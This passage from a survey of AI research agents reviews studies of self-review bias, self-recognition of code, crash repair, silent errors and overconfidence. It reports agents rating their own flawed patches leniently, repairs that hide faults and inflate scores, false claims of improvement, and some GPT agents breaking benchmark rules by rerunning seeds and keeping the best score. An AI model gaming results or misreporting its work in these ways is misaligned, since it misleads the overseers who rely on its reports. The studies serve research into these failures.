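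Raising every rating by the same amount would not lower the AUROC. Suppose two passing patches get ratings of 8 and 9 and two failing ones get 3 and 6. All four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. It stays at 1 if every rating goes up by one point, although a rule that approves anything rated 7 or higher would now let a failing patch through. But if only the failing patches gain two points, to 5 and 8, one pair becomes a tie and the AUROC falls to 0.875. The bias changed the real ratings in roughly this way, raising those of wrong patches more than those of correct ones.

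Khullar and colleagues found similar shifts in judgements of risk. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch after it had followed planted instructions to write unsafe code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. These tests had no independent measure of the true risk, so they show a change in judgement more clearly than a loss of accuracy, although 0 is probably the less accurate rating for a leak.

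Explicitly telling models who wrote the work made little difference to their ratings. In fresh contexts, the researchers told models that an unsafe patch was their own, told them that another model had written it, or said nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. This result may depend on the task, because *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which a "self" label alone shifted scores.

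More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating harmful code, and the bias neither rose nor fell consistently. This test covered only one model on one task, but other reasoning models also showed the bias.

### Recognising one's own code

Self-preference might arise because models recognise their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this with summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reports that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy in the 2024 study. Panickssery and colleagues also found that models favoured their own summaries more as extra training made them better at recognising them.

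Barkhordar and Thapa tried the same with code. They showed five models short Python solutions and asked whether they had written each one. Only a third of the solutions were the model's own, so always answering "no" would have been right 66.7% of the time. They therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model claims its own solutions and how often it disclaims those of others. Chance is 50%, and the models scored between 49% and 58% on every set of problems. GPT-5 claimed none of the 1,668 solutions it saw.

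Models seemed to do better when they had to pick their own solution from a pair. GPT-5 was right 81.9% of the time when the other solution came from Grok 4 Fast. But most models tended to claim the longer solution, whoever had written it. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) suggests that models use a similar heuristic based on quality, claiming the text that looks better.

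Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, built-in descriptions and type labels from the code and gave its variables neutral names. The programs worked as well as before, but GPT-5's accuracy at telling its own code from Grok's fell to 45.2%. A simple classifier trained to identify which model wrote the code was still 93.9% accurate, so the code still contained plenty of evidence that GPT-5 couldn't use when asked.

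The one clear case of self-preference also disappeared when the code was stripped. On the original code, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a neutral judge, chose Claude's solution in the same pairs 63.4% of the time, about 12 points less often. On the stripped code, the two judges chose Claude's solution 47.8% and 48.9% of the time. Claude had also favoured well-documented code when neither solution was its own, so its self-preference seems to have been mostly a preference for the style it writes in.

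Style appears to matter outside code as well. Żatuchin reports that in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models generally preferred model-written text, but their extra preference for their own was only 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. In another study Żatuchin cites, 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers, and eight favoured their own while nine favoured the other model's.

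### Commitment, familiar style or recognition

Familiar style cannot by itself explain self-attribution bias. A model rates a patch more leniently in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh context, even though the patch's style is the same in both.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that writing something acts as a commitment that biases later judgement, much as people defend choices they have already made. The evidence is mixed for a simple version of this idea, in which models try to stay consistent with whatever is already in their side of the conversation. If that were right, models should also rate another model's patch more favourably when it is placed there, and mostly they didn't. When models rated someone else's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, so a developer who tested self-review only on patches like these would have missed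 the problem. The simple version has more support from a set of computer-use scenarios written by others, where ratings shifted even though the model hadn't chosen the actions.

The blind spot appears with errors that the model never wrote and nearly vanishes in reasoning models, while self-attribution bias is strongest for the model's own work and persists when models reason. The two effects probably have at least partly different causes, so a remedy for one, such as "Wait", may not work for the other.

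Models are poor at recognizing their own text when asked, and *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that hints about the possible authors barely helped. But a model might react to its own text without being able to report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found signs of this in the entropy of models' predictions, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Each of five chat models had lower entropy, and so was more confident, when reading its own responses than when reading those of the other four.

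In Llama-3.1-70B, which they examined more closely, entropy was lower when the text was the model's own and when it appeared in the model's side of the conversation, and it was lowest when both were true. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias under similar conditions. Models could also report when someone else had written the start of their reply, but that ability relied on a different internal mechanism. This separation could explain why an explicit label has so little effect while the model's own earlier turn has a large one.

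Even so, "recognition" may be too strong a word. G. and Lindsey trace part of the drop in entropy to text that is predictable to the model, so familiarity may explain much of what looks like recognition. The best guess, inferred from separate experiments, is that self-attribution bias needs both familiar text and a conversation that presents it as the model's own. Neither study measured entropy and ratings on the same patches.

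### From patches to experiments

A fresh context removes the bias that comes from the conversation, but the model still has to be able to recognize the fault. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code after a formal solver had proved that it contained security flaws. They identified 70 of the 89 flawed programs (78.7%). The test included no sound programs, so it could not measure how often the models raise false alarms.

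*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones without knowing who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong implementations than for correct ones.

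Models did much worse here than in Khullar and colleagues' fresh-context test, where their ratings separated patches almost perfectly. The choice of errors may explain the difference. Cuadron and Gupta used wrong code that agents had submitted as finished, usually after it had passed the agents' own tests, so obvious faults would often have been caught already. The faults that an agent leaves in a finished experiment have survived similar checks, so the 53% may be the better guide to how well models detect them, though nobody has tested this.

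Review by a different model can make work better or worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude Opus 4.7's drafts worse.

All of these studies used patches, short answers, simple actions or small programs. An agent running an experiment may have spent hours in one session and written a plan, several scripts and a long series of interpretations, all in its own turns of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues didn't test sessions with many turns, or sessions in which software had condensed earlier material to save space. The bias could grow as the agent's own text accumulates, or shrink because test results and other outside information accumulate too.

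Some work uses experimental material but doesn't compare a model's judgement of its own work with its judgement of someone else's. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which the system's checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects that researchers had planted in scientific code. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can detect flaws that researchers added to published designs for machine-learning experiments.

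No published study appears to have made the direct comparison on experiment code. One could do it with the script from the earlier example, which dropped the unfinished answers. The agent that wrote the script would judge it in the original session and again in a fresh context, and a different model would judge it too. Each reviewer would need the same run record, since otherwise their verdicts might differ only because they had different information. The test would also need to include sound experiments, to measure false alarms.

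## Errors that crash the code and errors that do not

A crash shows that something is wrong, however leniently an agent judges its own work. Agents have become good at repairing crashes, but the same routine helps very little when code runs but returns a wrong number.

### How an agent repairs a crash

The agent runs the code, reads the error trace, edits the code and runs it again. The trace gives the type of error and usually the line where the program stopped. For example, an agent might train a model with the LightGBM library and pass the setting `verbose_eval`, which the installed version doesn't accept. Python stops with a TypeError at that line. The agent replaces the setting with one that works and reruns the script. If a different error appears, it repeats the process.

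The trace, which is external feedback from the interpreter, also helps to locate the fault, though the line that crashed may not be the one that caused the problem. For instance, a script that reads a data file with the wrong separator may crash only later, when it tries to use a column that doesn't exist.

### Early studies of self-repair

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models explain and revise their own programs, with and without the results of running them. One task was to translate 560 functions from C++ to Python.

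| Accuracy (%) | First program | Best revision without running the code | Best revision with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |

The scores in the last column are inflated in the same way as the early results that relied on an answer key, because the models revised only programs that failed the tests used for the final score. In another task, the models were shown only one of the three tests. GPT-4's score still rose from 72.8% to 80.6% with the test result, and to 76.4% without running the code.

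Tests also reveal some errors that do not crash the code. Of the translations that GPT-3.5 repaired, 61.9% had run but given the wrong output, and 38.1% had stopped with an error.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones from scratch, keeping the total number of programs equal. Starting with a varied set of first drafts helped more than repeatedly repairing a poor one. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for a problem and repaired each once, its success rate was 5% higher than with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two and tried ten repairs of each, its success rate was 3% lower than with 22 fresh programs.

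The weak point was working out why a program had failed. When GPT-4 used its own explanations, 33.3% of repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% when it used explanations from human programmers. These models are long obsolete, but both strategies relied on tests to recognise a correct program, and that still matters for research agents. Without such a test, an agent that writes 20 versions of an experiment cannot tell which of the versions that run are correct.

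### How often agents recover now

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AIDE, an agent that searches through many versions of a machine-learning program, recovers from crashes. AIDE ran with GPT-5-mini on nine prediction tasks, ten times each. It eventually got working code after 86.2% of its streaks of crashing programs, but it fixed only 41.4% on the first attempt and needed 6.43 attempts on average. In 17 of the 90 runs, it never produced a valid submission.

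Much of the waste came from repeated errors, because only the attempt directly after a crash had access to the error message, and other branches of the search kept making the same mistake. Au and colleagues added a shared list of failed calls and working replacements to every later prompt. Recovery (meaning only that later code ran) rose to 96.8%, first-attempt fixes rose to 72.4%, and every run produced a valid submission. GPT-5-mini is a small model, so stronger models' code probably crashes less to begin with.

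In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four agents each tried to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. Of the 400 attempts, 24 failed while building the software and another 31 failed before producing any number, together about 14%. Weaker agents accounted for many of these failures, and some packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. The agents in *FIRE-Bench*, mostly tested in August 2025, also had to install their own software, and the paper found that they did this well.

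Some current systems put fixes for crashes through ordinary software review. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), an agent uses logs from the surrounding training software to diagnose faults in it and proposes a fix, which must pass code review and integration tests.

An agent may later undo its own fix, though. *SecondChance* (2026) studied agents that use tools for everyday tasks rather than research. In one condition, agents corrected an error in 84 runs on one benchmark and later undid the correction in 13 of them, as they did in 4 of 58 and 1 of 26 such runs on two others. Counting failed attempts, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 agent calls per complete recovery, and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415.

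Recovering a whole interrupted run is a separate problem. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) found 128 public reports of people using features such as undo or resuming from a saved point, and only 19 described a full recovery. People may be more likely to write about failures, so the reports are a poor guide to the usual success rate.

### When the error message disappears

The repair loop stops once the code runs. AIDE, for example, sends programs that crash to a debugging step and programs that run to an improvement step, so a program with a silent error goes straight to improvement. If the error inflates the validation score, AIDE will rank that program above correct ones and build on it.

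Information that doesn't arrive as an error seems to have little effect on what these agents do. Au and colleagues put a deliberately misleading data analysis into AIDE's context. The agent mentioned it in 21% of cases and let it affect the choice of input variables in 5%. Ignoring a bad analysis is no fault in itself, but the agents never analysed the data on their own either. (Their standard prompts told them not to.)

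In *RECLAIM*, 55 runs failed at the crash stage, and far more failed later. In 63 of the later failures, the agent wrote the method itself without checking any part against the published numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file or model. A language model read the transcripts and assigned the labels for these 147 runs. In another 76, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but did not match the published result, which could reflect an error by the agent or ordinary variation between runs.

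Stronger agents checked their own rewritten methods more often, but they were no better at measuring the right file or model. Small trial runs were only slightly more common in successful attempts (45 of 73, or 62%) than in failed ones (148 of 299, or 49%). This makes sense if a trial run mostly shows that the code doesn't crash.

*FIRE-Bench*'s error types show how few research mistakes would trigger a repair. The last column is an inference from their definitions.

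| Stage | Error types | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A different method from the original study's; a different question | No |
| Implementation | Unsound code, such as a scorer that never extracts the answer | Often not |
| Execution | Too few samples; an endless loop; stopping before the experiment runs | No |
| Analysis | A wrong conclusion from the right data | No |
| System | Missing access, failed calls to a service, blocked actions, timeouts | Usually |

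Planning and analysis errors made up most of the failures. On some tasks that needed more computation, implementation and execution were the main problem.

One *FIRE-Bench* run closely resembles the earlier example of the dropped answers. The agent used 500 prompts to ask GPT-3.5 to predict hospital costs and lengths of stay for 100 patients, changing only each patient's stated race. Its script could read only 182 of the answers. The agent then compared predictions for the same patient under different stated races and concluded that GPT-3.5 favoured no group.

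Each comparison needed two readable answers. If the unreadable answers had been spread at random, about 13 of the 100 patients would have had both (0.364² ≈ 0.13). The agent reported the parsing rate and listed it as a limitation, but it didn't recover the 318 unreadable answers before drawing its conclusion. The original study had found racial bias. *FIRE-Bench* attributes the agents' failures on this task to their experimental design, so the missing answers may not have caused the wrong conclusion, but the agent had far too little data to rule out a modest bias.

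### Stopping with defects left

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, many of which start from a project that the researchers deliberately broke. The checks that the agent can see cover little more than file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the score comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as files with renamed fields or missing values. An agent can therefore fix every failure it sees and still leave serious defects.

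Most unsuccessful runs hit the 90-minute limit, but in 124 the agent stopped by itself. Fourteen of these were "false finishes", in which the agent had earned at least 0.75 of a possible 1 but still failed some hidden tests. Half of the false finishes came from one task, on which seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. This suggests that the models overlooked similar defects once the visible checks revealed no more errors.

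The other 110 early exits are harder to interpret. Kimi K2.6 had an average score of only 0.11 when it stopped early, so it may have given up rather than thought it had finished. (The paper's totals also disagree: its text counts 660 unresolved runs, while its score distribution implies 732.)

Agents often stop with much of their budget unused. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs. In 97.4% of its runs, agents submitted before using half of their token budget, and they tended to submit once the visible tests passed. In *RECLAIM* itself, unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget.

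### Repairs that hide the fault

A crash repair can itself create a silent error. Suppose the scoring script from the earlier example had originally crashed on the first response without an answer. The quickest repair is to catch the error and move on:

```python
for question in questions:
    try:
        scores.append(score(question))
    except ValueError:
        continue
```

The script now finishes and reports 74.0%, a 13-point gain. The repair also removed the error message that had pointed the agent to the unfinished responses.

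Assigning a default score of 0 to responses that crash the parser, instead of skipping them, gives the correct 59.2%, but only because those responses are failures. If the parser had crashed on correct answers in an unusual format, the same default would have marked them wrong. The agent therefore needs to check what caused the crash before it can safely use either repair.

*RECLAIM* reports that when a package wouldn't install on the cluster, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced it with a ported version that it never validated, and the auditor disqualified the result. On another paper, the same model rebuilt the failing package from source. That paper's scoring program then ran out of memory, so the model rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. Both repairs got past a crash, but only the second included evidence that the measurement hadn't changed. Successful runs that altered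 released code generally disclosed the change and showed that it did not change the scored calculation.

An agent may also skip a failing step. In one run of *Infinity Machine*, the agents were supposed to confirm that a mathematical problem was still open. Two literature services refused their searches because the agents had sent too many requests, and the system went ahead on the evidence of a single table. The final report disclosed this, so a reader could at least discount the claim.

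None of these studies counted how often crash repairs introduce silent errors. Counting them would require comparing the code before and after each repair, because the final output may look normal.

### Tests that share the code's mistake

An agent can extend the repair loop to silent errors by writing tests. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write ten tests for each programming problem and then use the results to repair their programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, about 90% of the tests' expected outputs were right, but only 59% of GPT-4o's test sets and 57% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had every expected output right.

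If the wrong outputs had been independent of each other, only about a third of the ten-test sets would have been fully correct (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The mistakes therefore clustered on particular problems. Misreading some problems altogether would produce such clusters, but so would differences in difficulty between problems.

Of Claude's first programs, 94.5% were correct. That fell to 87.2% when Claude repaired them using detailed feedback from its own tests, but rose to 97.6% when it used the benchmark's tests. When a program failed a self-written test on HumanEval, the test was wrong more often than the program. These false alarms do the most harm when most first programs are correct, as is also the case when models revise answers. On harder problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.3% when it repaired programs knowing only whether they had passed or failed its own tests.

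Showing the model a program's intermediate values, without an expected answer, avoids the problem of wrong expectations. In experiments by Chen, Tao and colleagues, this raised GPT-4o's score on one benchmark from 76.5% to 79.1%, though results for other models were mixed. A research agent can do something similar by printing its script's values at each stage.

In an experiment, a test that wrongly passes is probably more dangerous than one that wrongly fails. If the agent wrongly assumes unfinished responses don't count as attempts, it may write a test with three responses, one of them unfinished, and expect the script to score only two of them. The faulty script then passes because the test contains the same mistake.

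A better test takes its expected result from somewhere other than the code, such as the number of questions in the experimental plan. When successful agents in *RECLAIM* had to rebuild a method, for example, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it.

### Faults that agents did report

Agents sometimes find errors that don't crash the code. In *Infinity Machine*, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 for its searches, agents reported several faults in code from their human operator. One checking program crashed because it still contained unfilled placeholders, and both agents that ran into the problem worked around it and said so. Other faults caused no crash, including the duplicate benchmark files and invalid gradients mentioned earlier. A separate reviewer agent found a 1,000-day error in the reference date for a possible planet.

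This is good evidence that current agents can notice such faults, but it doesn't show how often they do, because nobody knows how many they missed. The operator had to fix other silent errors. In a chip-design task, the evaluator read the number of layout violations from the first routing pass instead of the last, and a simulation ran without producing any outputs. According to the paper, wrong numbers stayed out of its results because a person read the logs.

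In another run, every automatic check missed a reversed score. An agent had set up a search for a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input of a given length. The best known network for 31 inputs used 180 comparisons. The agent meant to give higher scores to smaller networks but entered the ends of the range the wrong way round, so that a network with *c* comparisons scored

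(*c* − 175) / 11.

A network of 186 comparisons therefore scored 1.0, the existing record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. If the system had found that new record, it would have reported a worse network as its best.

Nobody found a network of 179, so the error did no damage. But the agent that audited the task had calculated the record's score as 0.545, the value the intended formula gives. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this didn't match the actual score but failed to find out why. The system had tested whether its checker accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but it had never compared the scores of two valid networks of different sizes, which would have exposed the reversal.

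## Whether agents doubt surprising results

A plausibility check means comparing a result with what one expected before accepting it. In the sorting-network run, an agent compared the score with one that another agent had calculated. Usually nobody has calculated the right value in advance, so the agent needs a rough expectation, based for instance on the gains that similar changes have produced or on how much the score varies between repeated runs.

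In the earlier example of the dropped answers, an agent that expected a new prompt to change accuracy by two or three points would have questioned a jump of 13. If the bug had added only one point, the result would have looked normal. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes many outputs like this, where the numbers were plausible and the report was well structured, but the agent never questioned its invalid methods.

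### Why a large gain needs more doubt

Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments. Two produce large, real gains, and three produce equally large gains because of bugs, so three of the five impressive results (60%) are false. If ten of the other 95 experiments also contain bugs, only about 11% of the unimpressive results are faulty, even though the agent worked equally carefully on all 100 experiments.

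Large gains may be more likely than small ones to come from bugs. Large real gains are rare in most fields, but bugs that produce large gains need not be as rare, because a scoring error can add 30 points as easily as 3.

The agent should check such results rather than reject them, since rejecting them all would lose both real gains. A checker that catches 80% of false gains and wrongly flags 10% of real ones would, on average, flag 2.4 of the three false gains and 0.2 of the two real ones. Of the results that passed, 25% would still be false.

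### Claimed improvements and logged results

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) measured how often the improvements that agents claim are real, using the records of 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In 91 runs, agents further trained a small language model to do well on one of six tests (PostTrainBench). In 20, they optimised hardware designs (Chip-Bench, which has five tasks), and in eight they tried to train a small model faster than the record (the nanoGPT speedrun).

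An experiment ends in a verdict when the agent reads the result and judges it, for example as better or worse. To find these verdicts, a language model read each record five steps at a time and extracted quotes. A program then discarded any quote that didn't appear word for word in the step it was attributed to. When a question involved several steps, such as whether a check tested a particular claim, the model answered it three times and the majority answer was used.

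Agents gave a verdict and never withdrew it in 85% of speedrun experiments, 37% of the 6,115 PostTrainBench experiments and 24% of Chip-Bench experiments. Some models' logs leave out their reasoning, which may partly explain the low figures.

Chip-Bench and the speedrun also logged the real results of some experiments, so Shi and colleagues could test the verdicts on 150 experiments from Chip-Bench and 310 from the speedrun. They counted an improvement as real if it beat the best result so far in that run.

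| What the agent concluded | Really improved: speedrun | Really improved: Chip-Bench | Later experiment built on it: speedrun | Later experiment built on it: Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, 84% of the claimed improvements weren't real. Still, a result that the agent called an improvement was far more likely to be one than a result it had dismissed. On Chip-Bench, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result the agent hadn't judged.

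False verdicts also affected what the speedrun agents tried next. They built on 91% of the results they considered improvements, and 194 of their 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a gain that wasn't real. On Chip-Bench, agents followed up claimed improvements about as often as other results, so wrong verdicts there probably misdirected the search less.

The definition of a real improvement may make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. An agent might call a result an improvement because it beat the version it had just modified, even if an earlier version had done better. But that would not excuse the follow-up experiments if the agent believed it was building on its best version.

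### How noise produces gains

Shi and colleagues attribute the speedrun errors to noise. Repeating a run with the same configuration changed the loss (the error measure that training is meant to reduce) by more than most changes to the configuration did. When an agent tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score, it tends to pick one that scored well by chance.

Suppose an agent tests 16 new prompts that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and noise gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77, so the highest-scoring prompt will score about 63.5% on average. This looks like a gain of 3.5 points, but the prompt's expected score on a fresh test is still 60%. With four prompts, the expected maximum is 1.03 and the apparent gain is about 2 points.

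Real differences between the prompts reduce the problem without removing it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true effects, *e* that of the noise, and κ the expected maximum. If the errors are independent, the best candidate's expected advantage over the average candidate is

measured advantage = κ√(*s*² + *e*²)

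true advantage = measured advantage × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

With 16 prompts, *s* = 1 and *e* = 2, the winner appears 4.0 points better than average but is only 0.8 points better.

Noise can make a harmful change look good. If a change lowers accuracy by 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the change will appear to help 16% of the time, by about one point on average. This matters because most changes may be harmful. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and after the first rewrite only 4–39% of new versions improved on the current one.

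In the main study, the system kept any rewrite of the instructions that scored better on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. (At 60% accuracy, a score on 16 questions has a standard deviation of about 12 points from chance alone.) Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better final instructions. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

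*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports that single selection steps were no more accurate than chance at telling better versions from worse ones. Errors accumulated over the rounds, and separate runs of the same method diverged.

Some research systems now have rules for checking whether a gain is due to chance. *AutoScientists* (2026) estimates the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same code and accepts a gain immediately only if it is more than twice that standard deviation. A smaller gain must appear again with a new random seed before other agents build on it. The threshold is still fairly lenient, because if a new program were only as good as the old one, a single run of it would still beat a single run of the old one by that much about 8% of the time. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reruns the best result with several new seeds and reports their average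 instead of the original score.

Without such rules, agents may exploit noise. Among the PostTrainBench runs, Shi and colleagues found four cases in which GPT models broke rules. In three of them, the agents repeated one training recipe with different seeds and kept the best score.

Rerunning an experiment exposes lucky gains but not bugs like the dropped answers, so an agent that doubts a large gain has to consider both luck and bugs.

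### Evidence that does not change the conclusion

An agent may also have evidence against its conclusion and not use it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studied over 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example about which metal ions were in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

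For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and linked related steps to form graphs. The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns such as a result that the agent never used. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the sample size as 619.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
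|---|---|
| Ignored evidence at least once | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These figures are shares of runs, so they don't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. The 26% doesn't show how often agents revise a belief when evidence refutes it, because some agents may have had no refuted belief to revise. Agents ignored evidence more often in procedural tasks (82%) than in hypothesis-driven ones (60%), but they did well on many of the procedural tasks. Much of the ignored evidence may therefore have made no difference to the answer.

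The labels seem fairly reliable, since they matched human labels 95.7% of the time in a sample of 25 runs. But the models are old, and according to Science News, agents built on reasoning models still needed to be tested.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) used somewhat newer models in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* and could tell whether ignored evidence mattered. Agents investigated simulated organisms with 20 invented genes and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. They could raise, lower or block each gene's activity and observe three traits. They then had to name the fault and restore the traits to normal.

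Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 11. A change to another gene can compensate for a fault, so a successful repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. When experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, but after 14 more experiments the agent still blamed G008, although its repair worked.

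Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the same experimental records to find out where the reasoning failed. When the records included two possible causes and the result to expect from each, the models picked the right cause 88–100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, their accuracy fell to 51–74%. They could compare a result with a stated expectation, but often couldn't derive the expectation. A plausibility check requires both steps, so an instruction to "check whether the result is plausible" may not help much if the agent can't reliably estimate what it should have seen.

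The models also treated noise as evidence. On 43 results where the two predictions differed by less than the measurement error, the models recognised that the result was uninformative only 30–53% of the time. They usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer to the result. An agent that treats a tiny increase in a noisy score as an improvement makes much the same mistake.

### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

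An agent can get a correct result and still explain it wrongly. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) asked agents to find out whether the arrival times of light at a simulated detector could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's data supported its result, but its explanation contradicted the data or claimed more than they showed.

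Three of the five Claude agents that received no guidance made the same mistake. They measured the share of photons (light particles) that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's time range. At 10 metres, the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones could stretch the time range until nearly all the rest fell into its first quarter. In the first nanosecond, the muon share was higher (0.37, compared with 0.17 for electrons). None of these agents calculated this, although they had the data to do so.

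In another condition, Eulig planted a false claim in the instructions, which said that electrons would have the larger early share. All five agents rejected it when their data showed the opposite. They clearly caught the error, though the instructions had also told them to compute the relevant quantity. One of the five tested its own claim less carefully. It defended its preferred measure by saying that muon arrival times spread over 10–15 nanoseconds, while its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

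Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to make a prediction about a condition the agent didn't use to support its claim, and then testing that prediction. This would have exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. Exposing the other three required a calculation that depended on already knowing a good measure. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the episodes and was the only person to classify them, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

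### Whether failures get more scrutiny than successes

Agents might investigate disappointing results but accept good ones. This would bias their findings even if they corrected every error they investigated. Suppose 100 changes have no real effect, ten experiments contain bugs that add 10 points, and ten contain bugs that subtract 10. The average error is zero. If the agent investigates only the drops and fixes all ten bugs behind them, the average reported effect becomes +1 point, and all ten large gains that it reports are false. (Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, in which they hide the result until they have fixed the method, to avoid this bias.)

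No published study appears to have directly measured whether research agents doubt surprising results. Researchers could test this by planting the same kind of fault in two versions of an experiment, one where it raises the score and one where it lowers it, and comparing how often the agent looks for the cause.

The speedrun figures don't show that agents examined bad results more carefully than good ones. Agents were wrong about 84% of the improvements they claimed and only 1% of the results they dismissed, but real improvements were rare, so even an agent that assigned verdicts at random would have been right about most of the results it dismissed.

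*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a coding agent working in business software. A malformed request or wrong field name produced an error message that the agent could act on, but a poor business decision usually produced none. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The paper suggests that training on code, where a passing test usually means success, may teach agents to treat code that runs as a completed task.

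Kaddour, Patel and colleagues likewise found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that agents overestimated their success. Some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. The agents' estimates were best calibrated when they were asked to look for bugs, which suggests that they look less hard for faults when simply asked to assess the work.

Agents don't reliably rethink bad results either. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often kept their beliefs when new evidence arrived, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents did not respond creatively to feedback about poor research design. Both of its runs also ended with more than half the model-call budget unspent. Whether agents catch an error may depend more on whether it causes a visible failure than on whether it raises or lowers the score. This is an inference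 from separate studies, and both explanations could be partly right.

### Doubting a good fit

An agent that can't find the cause of a suspicious result can still report that it is uncertain. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether agents do this, in a study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Agents had to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores, and how quickly it loses heat to the air. They got one heating experiment, could design four more, and could fit a simulator to the data. For each property, they reported a range they were 95% sure contained the true value.

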